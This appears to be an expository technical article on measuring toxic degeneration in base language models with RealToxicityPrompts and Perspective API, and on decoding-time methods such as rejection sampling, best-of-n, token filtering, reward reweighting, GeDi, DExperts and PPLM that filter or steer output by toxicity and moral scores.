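# Filtering harmful language-model output with moral and toxicity scores

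## Toxic continuations and how they are measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web, to learn which words tend to follow which. A base model has had only this training, not the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and decline some requests. Given an opening, called the prompt, it writes a continuation. Because the web contains insults, threats and slurs, some continuations do too, even after inoffensive prompts. Researchers call this toxic degeneration.

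Some methods for reducing harmful output leave the language model unchanged and filter the text it generates. A second program scores each candidate word or passage, either for how likely readers are to find it abusive or for how well it agrees with common ideas of right and wrong. The system then discards the candidates that score badly or makes them less probable. Most of the founding experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Showing that a filter works requires measuring how harmful the text is without it, and that measurement depends heavily on the sampling method and the choice of prompts.

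### How a base model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of one factor per token:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

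A language model samples its continuations at random, so the same prompt gives a different continuation each time. Toxicity after a given prompt therefore has to be measured by how often the continuations are toxic.

Sampling from the full vocabulary works badly. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the thousands of individually unlikely ones add up to a real chance of nonsense at every step. Most systems therefore sample only from the more probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, then rescales in the same way.

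Suppose that after "The man at the door was" a model gives 0.40 to "tall", 0.25 to "angry", 0.15 to "waiting" and 0.12 to "wearing", and spreads the remaining 0.08 over everything else. Top-k sampling with $k=2$ keeps "tall" and "angry" and rescales their probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38. Nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps all four words, because the first three total only 0.80 and "wearing" raises that to 0.92. After "The capital of France is", a single token may hold nearly all the probability. Nucleus sampling might then keep just that token, while top-k would still keep $k$ of them.

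Temperature is a separate setting that raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at $T=0.1$ the model almost always picks its most probable token.

All of these decoding methods choose tokens by probability alone. If a slur is among the more likely next tokens, as it may well be halfway through a quoted rant, top-k and nucleus sampling both keep it as a candidate.

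### What counts as toxic

Researchers in this area usually measure toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit offers to outside developers and will close on 31 December 2026. Its definition of a toxic text is "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment; likely to make people leave a discussion". It gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The version in use in 2020 was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its developers calibrated the score as a probability, so about 70% of texts that score 0.7 should be ones that people would judge toxic. Most researchers use 0.5 as the threshold for calling a text toxic.

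The toxicity score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic and does not directly measure severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that only some readers notice.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their own judgement. Three of them read 100 web documents and 100 passages by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 passages, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective is thus weaker on machine-written text, which is what it scores in the benchmark.

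Non-normative text is a wider class that includes any description of conduct that breaks social norms, whatever its tone. For example, "She took the money from her grandmother's purse and let the nurse take the blame" is non-normative but not toxic, because it doesn't insult or threaten anyone and wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion. A good toxicity classifier should give that sentence a low score and let it through, while a filter built on moral scores should catch it.

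### The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark

Gehman and colleagues took openings written by real people from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences of 64 to 1,024 characters, scored the sentences for toxicity with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. A random sample would have contained very little toxic text, because only 2.1% of the corpus's documents score 0.5 or more.

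Then they split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as the human continuation. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens. They scored both halves separately. After they removed non-English text and overlong prompts, the set held 21,744 toxic prompts (scoring 0.5 or more) and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

Because of the even draw, many non-toxic prompts come from toxic sentences. Half of the 100,000 full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of their openings are, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, began sentences that scored as toxic when complete. Many of these prompts invite unpleasant continuations. Gehman and colleagues found that the non-toxic prompts that drew highly toxic text from every model they tried included some that broke off after a quotation mark or after words like "full of".

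*GLaM* (Du, Huang et al., 2022), a paper on a large Google model, reports the same problem with human continuations, which it used as a baseline. The human continuations of low-toxicity prompts were fairly toxic, which the paper attributes to the benchmark's sampling. Human continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic, since the offensive part of a sentence is usually in one half of it. The toxicity of the model's continuations, by contrast, rose closely with that of the prompt. The paper adds that text from Reddit links probably doesn't resemble the text other applications handle. A "non-toxic prompt" in this literature therefore differs from a typical user's request.

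### Two measures of toxicity

For each prompt, the tester samples $k$ continuations and scores them all. Write $s(c_{ij})$ for the toxicity score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts in all. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst score for each prompt and averages over prompts:

$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k}s(c_{ij})$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above:

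$$\text{TP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}s(c_{ij})\ge 0.5\Big]$$

If one prompt yields scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and another yields 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is 0.45 and toxicity probability is 0.5.

Gehman and colleagues sampled $k=25$ continuations of up to 20 tokens each, using nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ and a temperature of 1, and this setup became standard. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) still follows it, but scores toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, instead of Perspective. Du and colleagues also drew 25 continuations, but they used top-k sampling with $k=40$ and allowed up to 100 tokens each, which leaves far more room for toxic text.

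These are the results that Gehman and colleagues reported for models without any filter:

| Model | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

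CTRL, a model from the same period, takes a code word specifying the kind of text to write. Asking it for Wikipedia prose reduced toxicity only a little. Model size made no visible difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the GPT-2 in this test has 124 million, but their results are almost the same. The training data is a more likely cause. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Even with no prompt, a third of GPT-2's sets of 25 passages contained a toxic one.

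### Why the number of samples matters

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic. It counts a prompt as a failure if any of 25 attempts fails. When each continuation has the same independent chance $q$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one among $k$ is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q=0.01$ this comes to 22% for sets of 25 and 10% for sets of 10, so a tester who draws 10 samples reports less than half the toxicity probability for the same model. Published comparisons mix set sizes. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations for most of the detoxification methods they tried, but only 10 for one that was very slow to run, which makes the slow method look less toxic in comparison.

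Expected maximum toxicity climbs with $k$ as well. For GPT-2 without a prompt it was 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100.

One can run the formula backwards. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.48 over 25 samples would need only 2.6% of single continuations to be toxic. A small replication gives something to check this against. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew a single continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2, with the standard settings, and found 4.2% at 0.5 or above. Put 4.2% into the formula and the expected figure for sets of 25 is 66%, well above the 48% of 2020. The gap has an obvious explanation, which is that the risk isn't evenly spread. Some prompts produce toxic text again and again and most hardly ever do, and when failures bunch together like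 that, fewer prompts have at least one. (Some of the gap may have a duller cause. Surana and colleagues call their prompts non-toxic, but they also describe drawing them from a dataset with toxic prompts in it.)

Which figure matters depends on the use. The rate per continuation suits a writing tool that shows one suggestion at a time. A service that produces millions of texts will eventually produce its worst cases. Du and colleagues remark that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for an application.

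### Newer base models

The 2020 figures are too old to represent how current systems behave. Later measurements exist, but none repeats the original test exactly.

The most careful measurement is by Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They compared GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with three small open models from 2024 and 2025: Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, Google's Gemma 2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They used only the benchmark's "challenging" subset, 1,199 prompts that Gehman and colleagues had marked because they drew extremely toxic text from all the unfiltered models of 2020. With three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 0.639 for GPT-2 Large, 0.617 for Llama, 0.588 for Gemma and 0.295 for Qwen.

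Saglam and Kalogerias also ran two of the models at the older settings, 25 continuations at a temperature of 1. GPT-2 Large rose to 0.991 and Qwen to 0.637. The gap isn't quite a fair measure of improvement between generations, because the prompts were selected partly for being ones that a smaller GPT-2 model failed on. That made a figure near 1 almost guaranteed for GPT-2 Large, whereas Qwen had no part in the selection. It is also unclear what kind of model Qwen was. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B both as a base model and in an instruction-trained version. Saglam and Kalogerias don't specify which one they used, though they describe all four models as pre-trained without safety training. At the low temperature, Llama and Gemma are barely better than GPT-2 Large.

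The choice of prompts affects these numbers far more than the choice of model. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts for studying demographic bias, the same Llama at the same settings produced a toxic continuation for 0.3% of prompts, and GPT-2 Large did so for 1.4%. Llama's rate on the challenging prompts was 62%.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) covers prompts with toxicity scores above and below 0.5, taken from DecodingTrust, a suite of tests for language models. It reports toxicity probabilities of 98% to 99.5% on toxic prompts and 20% to 22% on non-toxic ones for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The instruction-trained Llama scored 63% on toxic prompts and 3% on non-toxic ones. This is weak evidence, because the paper misdescribes its measure. It defines toxicity probability as an average score, which can't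 be right, since the average maximum score it gives for the same toxic prompts is only about 0.85. The percentages only make sense as shares of prompts.

On that reading, base models of 2024 still followed toxic prompts with toxic text nearly every time. After harmless prompts, they did so less often than GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose rates were 48% to 50%. I trust the result for toxic prompts more, because Saglam and Kalogerias found much the same with Llama and Gemma. The apparent fall on harmless prompts could come from a different selection of prompts or from the grader. Google has changed Perspective over the years, which is why Saglam and Kalogerias re-scored every method in their comparison.

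### Measuring what a filter costs

Perspective rejects empty text, so Du and colleagues gave empty continuations a score of 0. Under this rule, a model that writes nothing has a toxicity probability of zero. Low toxicity scores therefore need to be accompanied by evidence that the text is still worth reading, and the two usual proxies are perplexity and distinct-n.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

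$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A model that always split its probability evenly among 18 possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 18. Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 18.04 for GPT-2 on web text similar to its training data.

Researchers use the formula in two ways, and the results are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues fed human-written text to each detoxified model to test whether it had become worse at predicting text. Saglam and Kalogerias used a larger model to score how fluent the continuations were.

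The perplexity of machine-written text also depends on which model scores it. Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's output with a larger model from the same family and got 3.54 for Llama and 4.28 for Qwen, which made Llama look more fluent. When Qwen3-14B scored both, the order reversed, with Llama at 4.46 and Qwen at 4.09. Temperature also affects perplexity, which for GPT-2 Large was 4.13 at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.66 at a temperature of 1.

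Low perplexity is no guarantee of good prose, since a text that repeats itself is very easy to predict. Distinct-n is there to catch this. For a set of continuations $C$,

$$\text{distinct-}n(C)=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-word sequences in }C}{\text{total number of words in }C}$$

"I do not know I do not know" has eight words and four different two-word sequences, so its distinct-2 is 4/8, or 0.5. Eight different words in a row would give 7/8. The measure drops as a text gets longer, because common words recur in any writing, so it is only useful for comparing sets of about the same length. It also doesn't measure whether a text makes sense, so a random string of words scores very well.

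## How a score changes what the model writes

A filter can accept or reject a whole continuation after the base model has finished it, or it can act before every token and change which word comes next. The same scorer can give very different results in these two cases. A classifier that works well on finished sentences may score half a sentence badly, and a rule that acts at every token has many more chances to make the text read oddly.

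In this section, $p$ is the base model's probabilities, $q$ is the probabilities after the score changes them, and $s$ is a score where higher is better. A moral score can serve as $s$ unchanged, and for toxicity, $s$ can be 1 minus the toxicity score.

### Choosing among finished continuations

The simplest method leaves the model's sampling alone. The system draws a continuation, scores it, keeps it if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise draws again. Let $G$ be the set of continuations that pass and $P(G)$ the base model's chance of writing one. The output then follows

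$$q(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/P(G) & \text{if } y\in G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so if one passing continuation was twice as likely as another before, it still is. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It takes $1/P(G)$ draws on average, which means two draws when half the continuations pass and 100 when one in 100 does. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, a method for steering text token by token, gave this inefficiency as a reason for looking elsewhere.

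Best-of-$n$ sampling fixes the amount of computation in advance. The system generates $n$ continuations and returns the one with the best score, even if that score is bad. Only the ranking matters, so a continuation with a toxicity score of 0.02 is always chosen over one with 0.03, although no reader could tell which is more toxic.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Their system drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none did, it returned the least toxic of the four. They trained a separate classifier to produce these scores, so that they weren't using Perspective both to select continuations and to evaluate the results. They also describe a version with no limit on the number of draws. To keep it from running forever, each continuation that misses the threshold still has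 a tiny probability $\epsilon$ of being accepted. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a bad enough prompt could take 100 million draws.

### When most continuations are toxic

Suppose each continuation of a prompt is toxic with probability $r$, independently of the others, and the classifier makes no mistakes. A system that draws $K$ continuations then has nothing clean to return with probability

$$r^K$$

If 4.2% of continuations are toxic, the rate Surana and colleagues measured for the smallest GPT-2, all four draws will be toxic about three times in a million. On a prompt where 90% of continuations are toxic, all four will be toxic 66% of the time ($0.9^4=0.656$), and it would take 29 draws to bring that below 5%.

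An average toxicity rate doesn't show how toxic output is spread across prompts, which affects how much filtering helps. If 95 of 100 prompts produce toxic text 1% of the time and the other five produce it 90% of the time, 5.5% of all unfiltered continuations are toxic. Best-of-four reduces this only to 3.3%, and almost all the remaining toxic text comes from those five prompts. If every prompt had instead produced toxic text 5.5% of the time, best-of-four would have reduced the rate to about nine continuations in a million.

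The benchmark's toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 returned texts is toxic, can make a useful filter look weak. On a prompt where half of the continuations are toxic, best-of-four reduces the rate to 6%, but the toxicity probability is still 80%.

Classifier errors also let more toxic text through on hard prompts, and drawing more samples doesn't fix this. For example, a classifier might wrongly pass 10% of toxic texts and wrongly reject 10% of clean ones. On the prompt with 90% toxic continuations, it would accept toxic text in 9% of all draws and clean text in another 9%, so half of the accepted text would be toxic no matter how many samples the system drew. With the same classifier and a 4.2% toxicity rate, only 0.5% of the accepted text would be toxic.

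### Removing tokens and reweighting them

Discarding 20 words because of one slur is wasteful. A token filter avoids this by acting earlier. Before each draw it sets the probability of every token below a threshold $\tau$ to zero and rescales the rest:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf 1[s(x_{\le t})\ge\tau]}{\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf 1[s(x_{<t},v)\ge\tau]}$$

Gehman and colleagues tried the crudest version, a word filter that ignores context and gives zero probability to every entry on a list of profanities and slurs. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, used a moral score that takes context into account. After top-k and nucleus sampling have narrowed the candidates for the next token, their program appends each remaining candidate to the text so far, computes a moral score for the whole sequence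 from its sentence embedding, and removes candidates that score below a threshold.

The filter could remove every candidate, so Schramowski and colleagues always kept at least five, chosen by score. But nucleus sampling often leaves only a few candidates, and when it leaves five or fewer, the filter removes none of them, even if they are harmful.

Reweighting keeps every candidate and changes the odds. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, gave each of the $k$ most probable tokens a reward $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and multiplied its probability by an exponential:

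$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,e^{\beta\rho(x_{\le t})}$$

The program does this by adding $\beta\rho$ to the token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, the adjustment can raise one token's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of $e^\beta$, which is 7.4 when $\beta=2$. A slur that is 100 times as probable as its best alternative therefore remains the most probable token until $\beta$ exceeds 4.6. Gehman and colleagues tested a simpler, related method, which raised or lowered each token's logit by a fixed amount learned from toxic and non-toxic documents, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

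An example with invented numbers shows how the two rules differ. The model has five candidates for the next word after the prompt "He found her wallet and".

| Next word | Base probability | Moral score | Filter at 0 | Reweighting by exp(2 × score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 0.40 | -0.6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| called | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| returned | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| opened | 0.10 | -0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |
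| posted | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Two quantities help in comparing the columns. Entropy, $-\sum q\log q$, measures how open the choice of word is. KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat.

| | Base model | Filter at 0 | Reweighting |
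|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moral score | -0.065 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Probability of a word scoring below 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 0.94 | 1.40 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The filter gets a higher mean score than reweighting and moves twice as far from the base model. Its KL divergence depends only on the share of probability it keeps, $P(G)$, and equals $-\log P(G)$, which here is $\log 2$. Reweighting leaves the choice of word almost as open as before, but it lets a disapproved word through about one time in seven.

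### The trade-off between score and KL divergence

The strength of 2 in the example was arbitrary, so a fairer comparison has to ask what the best possible trade-off is. Suppose each nat of KL divergence costs $\lambda$ points of score. The aim is then to find the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$J(q)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[s(y)]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Define a candidate answer by tilting the base model exponentially towards high scores:

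$$q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(y)=\lambda\log\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)}+\lambda\log Z$. Putting this in place of $s(y)$ turns the objective into

$$J(q)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $q^*$ is the single best choice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that several ways of training models on human preferences aim for the same distribution.

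When $\lambda=0.5$, reweighting by $e^{2s}$ maximizes the mean score minus $\lambda$ times the divergence from the original model. In the wallet example, this quantity is 0.14 for reweighting and 0.02 for the filter. If the exponent is raised from $2s$ to about $2.55s$, reweighting matches the filter's mean score of 0.37 with a divergence of 0.48 nats instead of 0.69.

That doesn't make the filter a mistake, because it solves a different problem. Any distribution $q$ that never produces a rejected text satisfies

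$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_G)-\log P(G)$$

where $p_G$ is the base model restricted to $G$ and rescaled. The smallest value comes from setting $q=p_G$, which is exactly what the filter does. If the requirement is that a particular slur must never appear, filtering is the mildest way to meet it. Reweighting at strength 2.55 would still choose "kept" or "opened" 10% of the time.

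Best-of-$n$ has its own formula. Rank all continuations by score and let $u$ run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The same ranking argument gives the chance that the best of $n$ outscores one fresh continuation, which is $n/(n+1)$.

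| $n$ | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Chance of outscoring a single draw, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 25 | 2.26 | 96% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when no single output is likely enough to turn up twice among the $n$ draws. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that this usually holds for language models, since any particular long text is very improbable.

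Rejection sampling, which stops at the first text to pass a sensible toxicity threshold, changes ordinary text much less than best-of-25 sampling can. If 96% of a prompt's continuations are acceptable, rejection sampling moves the distribution by 0.04 nats. Best-of-25 can move it by up to 2.26 nats, because it also chooses between acceptable texts based on meaningless differences in score.

A variant of best-of-$n$ draws $n$ continuations and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{s/\lambda}$, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this variant's output distribution approaches the ideal target $q^*$ as $n$ grows, with a KL gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the paper's bound on the gap is 0.30 nats for four draws and 0.05 for 25.

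### Multipliers from Bayes' rule

The exponential is one way to turn a score into a multiplier. When the scorer gives a probability that a text has some attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic, Bayes' rule supplies the multiplier directly:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P(a\mid x_{\le t})$$

The first factor comes from the base model and the second from a classifier. Yang and Klein built FUDGE on this formula. At each step, FUDGE computes the classifier's factor for the 200 most probable tokens. It needs only the base model's output probabilities, so the same classifier works with any model that splits text into the same tokens.

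Running a classifier on every candidate is expensive. An ordinary one has to process each possible next token separately, which for GPT-2's full vocabulary means some 50,000 runs per word. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got round this by using a small language model as the classifier. They trained it to write either desirable or undesirable text according to a code at the start. One run with each code gives the probability of every possible next token under both descriptions, and Bayes' rule turns the pair into a class probability. With both classes equally likely beforehand,

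$$P(a\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{P_a(x_{\le t})}{P_a(x_{\le t})+P_{\bar a}(x_{\le t})}$$

where $P_a$ is the small model's probability with the desirable code and $P_{\bar a}$ with the undesirable one. Words that are common under both codes cancel out. If the small model has learned from film reviews, for instance, it gives "cinematic" a high probability either way, and the word gains nothing.

GeDi modifies Bayes' rule by correcting for the length of the text and raising the class probability to a power greater than 1 to steer the output more strongly. It also removes the tokens with the lowest class probabilities, but it always keeps tokens above a set class probability, and it keeps enough tokens to hold a minimum share of the reweighted probability.

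Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, dropped the class probability and used the ratio itself. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, the "expert" $P^+$, and another on toxic comments, the "anti-expert" $P^-$:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is a toxic word, but the toxic model assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his", and the ratio lowers the probability of "her".

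The two formulas respond differently to the text already written. GeDi's class probability depends on the whole text so far and can't exceed 1. If the text already looks clearly non-toxic, the class probability is close to 1 for nearly every next token, and GeDi hardly steers. If the text looks toxic, the class probability is roughly proportional to the ratio, and the steering is strong. The length correction softens both effects. DExperts uses only the next token's ratio, so the same ratio has the same effect in a harmless recipe as in a quarrel. At $\alpha=2$, the value Liu and colleagues chose for detoxification, a word that is ten times more likely under the toxic model than under the non-toxic one has its weight divided by 100.

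A ratio of two small probabilities can also be very large by chance, which would make the model more likely to write a nonsense word. Liu and colleagues therefore first use top-k or nucleus sampling to exclude the base model's least likely words, whose probabilities are unreliable, so that the ratio cannot bring them back.

### Changing the model's hidden states

All the methods so far leave the network's internal computation alone. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changed it while the model was writing, without altering any of its trained weights. Their method, PPLM, uses the key–value history, a set of numbers that the network stores for each earlier token and uses to compute the next one. A small classifier estimates from the network's hidden state how likely the text is to have the attribute. Its gradient then gives the direction in which to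 shift the stored numbers to raise that estimate. With $H$ for the history and $\Delta H$ for the change,

$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log P(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log P(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how far the rule evens out large and small gradients. The program repeats this step three to ten times for every token. Then it computes the next-token probabilities again from the altered history and samples one.

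Left to itself, this procedure quickly produces bad text. The classifier has learned to tell one kind of ordinary writing from another, and the gradient leads to hidden states that it scores highly but that no ordinary writing would produce. Dathathri and colleagues compare the results to the doctored inputs that fool image classifiers. They added two restraints. One is a penalty on the KL divergence from the unaltered model, which they include in each update. The other mixes the altered probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones at the end:

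$$q(x_t)\propto\tilde p(x_t)^{\gamma_{gm}}\,p(x_t)^{1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

"Plug and Play Language Models" reports that values of $\gamma_{gm}$ between 0.8 and 0.95 work well, so the original model's probabilities get little weight. The method can also sample several texts, discard those with low distinct-n as repetitive, and return the one that the classifier scores best, which adds best-of-$n$ sampling to the steering.

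PPLM needs access to the network's internals, which companies that sell their models through an API don't provide. It is also slow. Krause and colleagues, who developed the competing method GeDi, timed PPLM at 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for the model alone and 0.095 with GeDi. Unlike exponential reweighting, PPLM has no exact formula for the distribution it produces, so nobody can calculate in advance how much a given step size will change the text.

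### Why unfinished sentences get wrong scores

A token filter has to act before the sentence is finished, and a few more words can change the sign of a phrase's moral score. In the wallet example, the filter removed "kept", but the sentence might have continued "kept it safe until she came back". On the scale that Schramowski and colleagues built, "killing" scores -0.9 and "killing time" scores 0.4, while "helping" scores 0.5 and "helping a thief" scores -0.2. A filter with a threshold of 0 would therefore block the harmless "killing time" at its first word but allow the first word of "helping a thief".

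Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness, which Welbl and colleagues noticed in the benchmark. Cutting off every continuation after 20 tokens can split the last word and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. A token filter scores incomplete text at every step.

Yang and Klein call a constraint prefix-checkable if a program can guarantee it by never choosing a word that immediately violates it. A ban on certain words is prefix-checkable, but moral acceptability isn't, because it depends on the whole sentence.

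A token filter can lead to strange text even when its scorer makes no mistakes about the text so far. Suppose the next word is either "full" or "late", each with probability 0.5. Every continuation after "late" is acceptable, but after "full of" the filter rejects 99% of the probability. With rejection sampling on complete texts, "full" would appear in only 1% of the output. The token filter accepts "full" because the text is still harmless at that point, so the word appears half the time. The rest of the sentence must then come from continuations that had only 1% of the probability, which are likely to be strange.

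One remedy is to train the scorer to predict how the text will turn out. Yang and Klein cut off each training text after every token and gave each fragment the label of the complete text, so their classifier estimates the chance that the complete text will have the attribute. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model similarly, minimising the squared error of its prediction at every point in the text, with more weight on later points. The prediction that minimises this error is the average final score of the training texts that begin with the same fragment.

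That average depends on who wrote the training texts. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model on about two million human comments, so it learned how commenters finish sentences, and a base model may finish them differently. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch in an experiment on rhyming couplets by training on ten million texts that GPT-2 had generated.

### Looking ahead over whole futures

What the ideal token rule would be follows from the target $q^*$. Add up $q^*(y)$ over all the continuations $y$ that start with the same tokens, and the next-token probabilities come out as

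$$q^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb E\big[e^{s(Y)/\lambda}\,\big|\,x_{\le t}\big]$$

where $Y$ is a complete text that the base model might write from this point. So the right multiplier is the average of $e^{s/\lambda}$ over all possible endings.

This is close to what reward-augmented decoding computes, but not the same, because averaging comes before the exponential there. Take two words whose endings both have an average score of 0.2. After one word every ending scores 0.2, and after the other, half the endings score 0.9 and half score -0.5. At $\lambda=0.5$ the correct multipliers are 1.5 and 3.2, while a rule that exponentiates the average gives both words 1.5. Preferring the riskier word looks reckless, but the later steps reweight as well and will mostly steer the sentence to its good endings. For a yes-or-no attribute the discrepancy disappears. There the correct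 multiplier is simply the probability of ending up with the attribute,

$$P(a\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{x_{t+1:T}}p(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{\le t})\,P(a\mid x_{1:T})$$

which is the quantity that FUDGE's classifier estimates.

This sum is too large to compute directly, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions left to fill, it has about $10^{94}$ terms. Sampling gives an estimate, but trying ten endings for each of 50 candidate tokens at each of 20 steps means generating 10,000 endings for one short text.

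Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, replace the base model with a simpler one for this step only. The substitute is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a limited number of hidden states and produces one token from each. In such a model the next state depends only on the current one, so a program can add up all the futures by working backwards from the end. It also needs a simple scorer. TRACE, an earlier method from the same group, uses a classifier whose probability for a whole text is a product of one factor $w(x)$ per token. If $B_t(z)$ is the expected product of the factors still to come when the model is in state $z$ after token $t$, then $B_T(z)=1$ and

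$$B_{t}(z)=\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z)\Big[\sum_{x}P(x\mid z')\,w(x)\Big]B_{t+1}(z')$$

The computation grows linearly with the length of the text instead of exponentially. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so the program can do it once and store the results.

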